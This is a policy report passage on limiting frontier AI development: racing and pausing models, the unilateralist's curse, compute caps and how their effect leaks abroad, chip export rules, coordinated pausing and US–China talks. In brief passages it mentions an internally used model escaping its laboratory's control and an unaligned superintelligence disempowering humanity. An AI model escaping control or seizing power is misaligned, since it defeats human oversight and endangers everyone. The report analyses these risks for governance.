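In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Both figures are for the time needed to reach the present frontier, and they say it is unclear how much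 longer it would take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The six-month estimate is close to the measured lag between American and Chinese developers, so it would be too short if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and too long if a pause strengthened them.

#### When delay is worth having

A delay gives people more time before the danger arrives, even if nothing else improves. It is worth much more if they use that time to reduce the danger.

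In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends on how far the most capable firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety level. When firms pace themselves, the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing until it catches up with the leader.

Suppose safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed, and the leading firm is six months of full-speed work ahead of safety. The leader would need to pause for a year to let safety catch up. If a rival four months behind the leader keeps working at full speed, it draws level after four months. By then safety has gained only two months, a third of the gap, and both firms would have to pause for another eight months to close the remaining four.

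Firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing, in which firms hold back, can be stable, and at high levels only pacing can. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Delay can also do harm if it lets a careless developer build a system first. In an invented example, a careful leader's system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless follower's would have a 20 per cent chance. Public safety research reduces the follower's risk by 3 per cent of its current value each month. After a six-month delay, the follower's risk is 16.7 per cent, still higher than the leader's 10 per cent. The delay would have to last about 23 months for the follower's risk to fall to that level.

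This comparison counts only the risk from the first system, which is right if a safe first system would protect the world from later ones. If it would not, the follower's system adds its own risk whether or not the leader goes first, so stopping the leader removes a 10 per cent risk without adding any. People who think a careful company must stay ahead are therefore assuming that arriving first gives it some lasting power to protect others.

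### When a rival may never stop

Two developers can both see the danger and still fail to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, August 2026) models two firms that advance at the same steady speed until they stop for good. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If one firm stops, the danger continues as long as the other keeps advancing.

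Early on, profit outweighs danger, and each firm continues no matter what its rival does. Beyond a certain point, a firm would rather stop if its rival has stopped too. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop as well.

#### Slow detection

If detection takes time, a firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices. Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, the hazard is a constant λ that exceeds α, and firms discount future profits at rate r. Endless racing is then a stable outcome if the average time needed to detect a stop is at least:

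(λ − α + β) ÷ (r × α)

In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1, so the limit is 15 units of time. If a unit is a year, a racing pair faces a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year and would keep racing only if a stop took 15 years or more to detect. Rivals would surely notice sooner. With a discount rate of 0.5, the limit falls to three years, so slow detection is more of an obstacle for impatient firms. Even above the limit, the firms may still stop rather than race forever.

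#### Doubt about the rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Using the same illustration, with an average detection time of two years, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Each firm's belief that its rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Firms that are willing to stop may do so immediately or race forever |
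| Above about 17% | Endless racing is no longer certain, and becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm puts the chance at 50 per cent, the probability that two firms both willing to stop will race forever is at most about 4 per cent. The thresholds are low because the illustration assumes extreme danger. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1, firms need to put the chance at about 38 per cent or more to avoid certain disaster. Firms need more trust when the danger is smaller, because they lose less by racing.

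Faster detection does not always help. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can agree to stop together when detection takes more than about 2.3 years. With somewhat faster detection, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about seven months.

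Fudenberg and Koh do not model a rule that covers only one firm. The rival that never stops in their model can represent some uncovered developers, such as a company that considers the danger negligible or a government that wants the technology at any cost. But another company outside a cap may stop if it sees the danger and knows that its main competitor has stopped. A public and enforceable cap on the competitor would provide that knowledge.

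In the main version of the model, capping the other firm would achieve nothing against such a rival, because the frontier would advance at the same speed. In an appendix, the hazard depends on how many firms are still active, so each firm that stops may reduce the danger. Both versions assume a fixed speed and an irreversible stop, so neither allows a rival to slow down or the stopped firm to resume work.

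### One mistaken developer among many

A developer with good intentions can still cause harm if it underestimates the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants to do what is best for everyone and any member can take some action alone. The most optimistic member decides whether the action is taken, so the group acts more often than it should.

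An earlier version, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. He thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The paper also gives a formula. If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one acts is:

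P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the action's true value is −1 and the agents' estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. The probability that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. A rule that binds six of the ten reduces that probability to 50 per cent, and a rule that binds nine reduces it to 16 per cent. Under these assumptions, the risk becomes small only when the rule covers nearly every agent.

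Agents can also correct for the curse by acting only when they expect a large benefit. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 when there are two agents and 1 when there are four. Or they can leave the decision to a single authority, which removes the bias towards action if the authority is itself unbiased.

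The model fits AI only partly. Developers have commercial reasons to go ahead, which makes the problem worse, but they also read the same research, so their errors are not independent. Stopping unilateral action has drawbacks too. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

When everyone must agree, errors can also block a good treaty. If a treaty with a true value of 1 needs ten governments, and each makes errors of the same size, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one wrongly refuses. An agreement that must eventually cover everyone would therefore do better to take effect before everyone has joined.

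### The case for near-universal limits

Proposals for worldwide limits on training began appearing soon after the first highly capable chatbots. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

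Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most detailed case for covering every developer. They argue that nobody, including careful companies and regulators, knows how to align a superintelligent system with human values, and that an unaligned system would be able to disempower humanity permanently, whoever built it. If only cautious developers stopped, others would keep working towards such a system, so a halt "must extend to all countries". The halt would last until researchers had solved the main alignment problems, which could take decades.

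On this view, careful developers are hardly safer than careless ones, and the danger depends on whether any developer succeeds. A partial rule can gain a few months or years, but the researchers would need much longer.

The limits are much lower than in any current law. Training above 10^24 FLOP, one-hundredth of the American threshold, would be illegal. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B would slightly exceed this limit, and DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would also be too large. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

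The limits are so low partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and partly because better methods keep reducing that amount. To slow that reduction, the agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training. It would cover universities in every country with a strong computer science department, whereas a rule on record-breaking runs might need to bind fewer than ten companies.

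Even MIRI's proposal would start with partial coverage, through an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly all the others. They estimate that the two would have a couple of years to do this before the next developer caught up. If it took five years, the partial agreement would only have postponed the problem.

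The case depends on its premises about danger. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and they argue that even this risk would justify a halt. In Gan's baseline, a common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 per cent. But Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent. If those estimates are right, there would be far less risk to remove.

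Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and some governments might misuse their new powers. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, someone who gives great weight to future generations may accept these drawbacks. Someone who expects AI to save many lives, or who trusts developers to solve alignment in time, may prefer a shorter delay.

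### When partial rules are enough

Scher and colleagues distinguish extinction from disasters that humanity could probably survive, such as mass unemployment, large cyberattacks and oppressive surveillance. They think a global halt would help with these too, but many such harms can be reduced without one. Each developer contributes a share of the harm, so a rule that covers only some developers can reduce the total.

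Suppose covered developers account for 80 of 100 units of AI-assisted fraud, and better safeguards cut that to 40. If leakage adds back 30 per cent of the reduction, total fraud still falls by 28 units. Victims benefit even though the rule did not cover one-fifth of the original fraud.

A rule may also need to cover everyone able to publish a sufficiently dangerous model in order to prevent some harms that humanity would survive. One poorly protected open-weight model could cause an incident that New York and Illinois would class as catastrophic. Once the model's parameters are public, safeguards at other companies offer little protection.

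A rule can also prevent a weakest-link disaster without covering every developer, as long as it binds every company that can afford the dangerous runs. A rule on fewer companies may work for a time if the others depend heavily on them, or if the delay is long enough to develop a defence. For example, six months might be enough to repair the software flaws that a new model can exploit, so that later models with the same skill do less damage.

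These conditions may not last, because more efficient training lets more developers build models with the same abilities. A rule that covers every dangerous training run in its first year could miss many such runs by its third.

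## How rules can reach developers outside them

A government that caps training has no direct authority over a laboratory in another country. But if that laboratory wants to sell to the regulating country's citizens or buy chips that its companies design, the government can set conditions on those sales. It can also compensate its own developers for complying, or persuade other governments to adopt the same rule.

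### Conditions on sale

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under its preamble, a provider needs a policy for complying with European copyright law even if it trained the model outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage by training where the law is weaker.

A condition on sale removes most of the benefit of moving a training run and stops foreign rivals from undercutting covered developers within that market. But it works only if developers would rather comply than lose the market. In the earlier invented example, a cap cost a developer $400 million in expected profit. If a fifth of that profit came from Europe, the developer would accept European duties costing up to $80 million but would leave Europe rather than accept the cap. Developers do sometimes withhold products. In 2024, Meta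 said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the European Union because the regulatory environment was unpredictable.

#### The carbon border charge

The European Union tries to reduce carbon leakage with a border adjustment, a charge that puts foreign producers under the same burden as domestic ones. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay for the emissions released in making these goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. In the simulations that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border adjustments reduced average leakage from 14 to 6 per cent. They can't eliminate it, partly because they don't stop leakage through cheaper fuel.

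The charge is too new to test those simulations. Importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, and the charge starts very low because European producers still receive many free permits. Suppose a tonne of steel causes 1.6 tonnes of emissions, exactly the European benchmark, and a permit costs €80. The importer would owe about €3 on a tonne imported in 2026 and €128 on one imported in 2034, when the charge reaches its full level. Even complete trade figures for 2026 would therefore be of little use for testing the simulations.

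Foreign governments reacted sooner. In 2025, Turkey passed a law to create its own carbon market, and China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium. A government that prices carbon itself keeps money that its exporters would otherwise pay in Europe. But China had planned the extension for years, so the European charge was at most one reason for it.

#### What a border rule misses

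A foreign steelmaker can lower its European carbon charge by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere, without necessarily reducing its total emissions. An AI developer could similarly sell a smaller, well-tested model in Europe and a larger, less carefully tested one everywhere else. Neither the carbon charge nor the AI rule covers production that never enters the European market.

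Models used only by their developers are a bigger gap. According to the preamble, the Act's duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory might use such a model to automate its own research, and the model could be stolen or escape the laboratory's control without ever being sold. A condition on sale therefore protects better against misuse by customers than against dangers that arise during development.

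### Conditions on chips and rented computing

A developer that can do without European customers still needs chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed regulating the companies that own large data centres and provide computing to AI developers. These companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check whether those customers followed the rules, and deny computing to those that did not.

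The billing records and basic technical data that compute providers already hold can indicate whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. But providers cannot tell what a model is learning from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They are therefore better placed to enforce a cap on training compute than a duty to train carefully. Heim and colleagues would also apply providers' duties to companies that use their own data centres, because a developer could otherwise avoid checks by becoming its own provider.

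This would make it harder for covered developers to rent computing abroad and for uncovered rivals to expand, as long as providers everywhere had similar duties. Otherwise, customers would move to providers with fewer checks, causing the same kind of leakage. Heim and colleagues say their scheme therefore depends on adoption by many countries.

The proposal built on a 2023 executive order under which American cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report foreign training of highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since used export controls to regulate rented computing, but these restrict particular countries rather than enforce limits on training.

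#### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule on renting advanced chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

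A cluster of 750 chips is far too small to train a frontier model. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, it would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. It could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, so Chinese developers can still rent enough computing power for smaller models without triggering the requirement.

The rule addresses several obvious workarounds. It adds up the computing that a company gets from linked data centres and counts access through intermediaries. It also covers customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Chips already installed abroad can require authorisation if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a data centre refuses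 to provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must assume that the data centre is breaking the rule.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so a supplier or regulator must be able to tell whether a customer uses the chips for anything else.

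The rule would limit only some of the leakage from a future American cap. It makes it harder for Chinese developers to expand by renting chips, but it would not stop an American laboratory from moving a run abroad. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if their suppliers report monthly. Those reports could help officials notice that a run had moved. To prevent such moves, the United States would have to allow chip sales only to data centres that refuse runs above the cap from any customer.

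A restricted company could also use an intermediary to order chips from a factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories that make or package other companies' chips, and the November rule tightened them. These rules don't stop China from making its own chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build a domestic supply. He added that they were probably many years behind. Bessent was defending his government's policy, but if he is right, controls on inputs could limit leakage for years.

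#### Whether restrictions push work out of sight

Gomes objects that restricting access to AI can move risky activity to places where nobody monitors it. Users who lose access to open-weight models or supervised cloud services may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved software or providers outside Western rules. Countries without their own data centres would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. In this report's terms, such restrictions could raise the danger ratio even if they reduced total activity.

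The evidence for this is uneven. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors dismantled it. At about $31,000 each, that would be around 5,000 chips, a twentieth of the number in the earlier example of a month-long run at the American threshold. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. This shows that bans on everyday use are hard to enforce, but it is weak evidence about frontier training, which needs a large building and a great deal of electricity.

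The objection is therefore stronger for modified open-weight models than for record-breaking runs. Gomes proposes offering a supervised alternative for both. For example, governments could subsidise monitored cloud services, so that researchers and companies with legitimate uses had little reason to hide. People who wanted to avoid supervision would still do so. Gomes prefers to build checks into the chips themselves, with hardware that records training or limits unapproved work. This would allow open-weight models to circulate more freely. But chips already in use don't have this hardware, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out.

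### Paying for the cost of caution

Governments can also reduce leakage by compensating covered firms, as the European carbon market does with free permits. Suppose a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, permits cost €80, and the government gives it 1.6 free permits for each tonne it produces. The steelworks then pays €32 per tonne of steel instead of €160. It still saves €80 for every tonne of emissions it avoids, but has much less reason to move production abroad.

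Tying free permits to production gives the owner a reason to keep the steelworks running. If the number of permits were fixed based on past output, the owner could close the steelworks, sell the permits and build a new plant outside the rule. But tying permits to production also keeps steel cheaper than it would be under a full carbon price, so builders have less reason to use less of it.

The closest counterpart for AI would be a subsidy for safety work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them compete. It examines what happens when the price of compute changes or a government subsidises some of the developers.

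When developers are alike, a higher price for compute improves safety only if performance responds more strongly than safety to the scale of spending. Otherwise, the higher price reduces precautions more than speed. A tax on compute could therefore make AI more dangerous, even though developers would use less compute.

Subsidies can also reduce safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, and subsidizing a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps too. But subsidizing one that is only slightly more concerned often makes the world less safe. Officials would therefore need to know how much developers differ in their concern for safety, which is hard to establish when each company wants to appear the most responsible.

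When a developer's precautions are expensive, a subsidy can keep its customers and investors from leaving. Subsidies are much less effective against leakage caused by a cap on training. A government could remove a developer's reason to train abroad by paying it the $400 million it expected to earn from a forbidden run. But a rival not covered by the cap could still produce a better model and win the developer's customers. The government would also need to attach conditions to the payment, or the developer could spend it on other capability research.

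### Clubs and treaties

Conditions on sale and supply are more effective when many governments adopt them together. *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes a group of countries that agree on a carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, no stable group cuts emissions by much without tariffs, because each country gains by leaving the cuts to others, but even small tariffs can sustain a large group that makes substantial cuts.

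A country has reason to join when:

cost of joining < its own benefit from the rule + penalty it avoids by joining

Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all goods to a charge on their carbon content, because only a small part of a country's emissions comes from making exports. The wider tariff gives governments a stronger reason to join the club, but existing trade law would have to change to allow it. The club's members must also buy enough from countries outside it that exclusion would hurt those countries.

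#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used a similar penalty. Members banned trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, unless those countries showed they were following the rules anyway. A company could not profit for long by moving production outside the treaty, because its largest markets would be closed to it. Poorer countries received more time to phase out the chemicals and, from 1990, money to help them do so. By 2009, every member state of the United Nations had joined.

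Trade bans were only part of the reason for this success. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available, so the penalty only had to outweigh a modest cost. The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as some electronics, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty with a model that never leaves its developer, because an importer cannot tell from a medicine or a piece of software whether an illegal model helped to design it.

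#### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) applies the club idea to AI by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries, not individual companies. A certified country would have to enforce agreed standards on developers within its borders. Members could ban imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make both restrictions a requirement for certification. International bodies already do similar checks on how governments supervise airlines, ships and banks.

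Certification reduces the benefit of moving to a country with weak rules, because a company there loses customers and chips. It also gives the government a reason to regulate developers that don't sell abroad, since the country could lose its certificate because of one careless company. Certification therefore goes further than the EU AI Act, which concerns only providers that enter the European market.

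A chip ban could be a more effective penalty than a tariff. If a government expects to gain $20 billion by allowing unrestricted training, a tariff that costs it $5 billion in trade won't persuade it to join the club. A chip ban would remove the $20 billion gain by preventing the training. But this advantage shrinks if the country can make chips itself or already has enough of them. A large country can also retaliate, so excluding China would be riskier for the club than excluding a small potential haven.

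### Restraint that depends on others

A developer or government can also promise to slow down only if enough others do the same. Until enough others commit, nobody slows down, so uncovered developers have no new customers or staff to gain. The Montreal Protocol, for example, took effect only after at least eleven countries, representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

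The weakness is that the condition may never be met. Suppose five equally large developers each have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a pause, and their decisions are independent:

| Developers needed to start | Chance that the pause starts | Most activity it could leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 33% | None |
| At least 4 | 74% | 20% |
| At least 3 | 94% | 40% |

Letting a pause start without one of the developers more than doubles the chance that it happens, but allows some leakage. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how careless the absent developer is and whether it has spare chips. It would make more sense to start the pause once developers with a set share of compute have joined, much as the Montreal Protocol used a share of consumption, than to count companies.

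The developers also need to coordinate when they stop training. If each promises to stop once the others have stopped, all could keep their promises and still train forever. Agreeing on a date to stop would solve this, provided they could check one another's compliance soon afterwards.

#### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities should stop training and deploying it and notify other developers. Those developers would then stop work on similar models until researchers had analysed the danger and put precautions in place. All the developers would also stop publishing related research and would not release the weights of frontier models, which would leave outsiders with less to copy.

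A pause of this kind is easier to accept than a general halt because it is meant to be rare and has a stated reason. It also keeps a developer that reports a danger from falling behind the other participants. Without that protection, a company might prefer not to look for dangerous capabilities.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire the same auditor, who would notify them all when one developer's model failed a test. In the fourth version, a law would require the tests and the pause. Without a law or contract, the scheme relies on goodwill. But an agreement among competitors to stop work could violate antitrust law, which restricts deals that limit competition. Alaga and Schuett suggest that having an outside body notify developers might avoid some antitrust concerns.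 A legal requirement would suit developers that distrust one another, but it would cover foreign developers only if their governments passed similar laws.

The proposal does not define "similar", and a definition would be difficult to settle. If it is too narrow, a rival can reach the same capability with a slightly different design. If it is too broad, one failed test could stop much of the industry, and developers would be less willing to join.

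#### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that, according to experts, the companies wanted a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules, because no company could credibly slow down alone.

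OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic, and xAI was the only conspicuous absence. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Geoff Penington signed but warned of antitrust problems.

The statement's restraint probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it left the hardest decisions for later. It did not specify what level of danger should trigger a slowdown or who would decide. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it understated the danger and that better security and oversight would not control self-improving superintelligence. thezvi regards the vagueness as a reasonable concession to win broad support, because governments cannot build the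 means of verification at short notice.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed requiring outside testing for models above a compute threshold and giving the government power to block the deployment of dangerous ones. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori replied that the world needed to restrict development rather than deployment. The difference matters for leakage because a US power to block deployment would not cover models that developers use only internally, and a rival abroad could still release its own.

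In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. A developer can admit evaluators without giving up much of its lead. Anthropic could not complete the other two steps without competitors and governments. The evaluators could still make those steps more likely, because companies are more willing to hold back if someone they trust can confirm that their rivals are holding back too.

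#### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

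*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the US-China AI dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development. At the November summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to play a central role. China has not offered to limit its own training either.

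The dialogue could still reduce the harm from leakage. Better testing in China would lower the danger ratio, even if Chinese developers trained more in response to an American cap. An incident channel could give both governments some practice in exchanging sensitive information. But the technology analyst Paul Triolo, cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report from 19 November, said the details of the channel had not yet been settled.

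An agreement on training would need much more, including a shared limit and a way to check large data centres. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

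### Whether wider coverage protects incumbents

Critics of broad AI rules often say that large companies support them to keep out competitors. An established developer can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and secure buildings over more customers. The $10 million a year in the earlier example is at most 2 per cent of a large developer's revenue, but it would be 20 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 million. A club could similarly keep out countries if only those with existing AI companies could afford certification.

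People usually reply that the rules can exempt small developers. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued that regulation should spare companies not at the frontier. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that duties on data centres would affect only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They expect the effect on competition to be limited but acknowledge that the question needs more study.

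This reply is convincing for testing and disclosure but weaker for a cap, which prevents new companies from training larger models than the leaders already have. The leaders would keep their existing models, customers and income while everyone else stopped short of overtaking them. Subsidising the most capable developer, a policy sometimes recommended in the model by Jensen and colleagues, would increase that advantage.

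Exempting small companies can also recreate the leakage that wider coverage was supposed to prevent, especially if the exemption depends on revenue, as it does in the state laws. An exemption based on the size of training runs would still spare most small developers, but a company that wanted to challenge the leaders would face the same cap. Regulators could reduce this unfairness by making the cap temporary or by requiring the leaders to give competitors access to their models on reasonable terms. That access would need safeguards because it could also help uncovered developers catch up.
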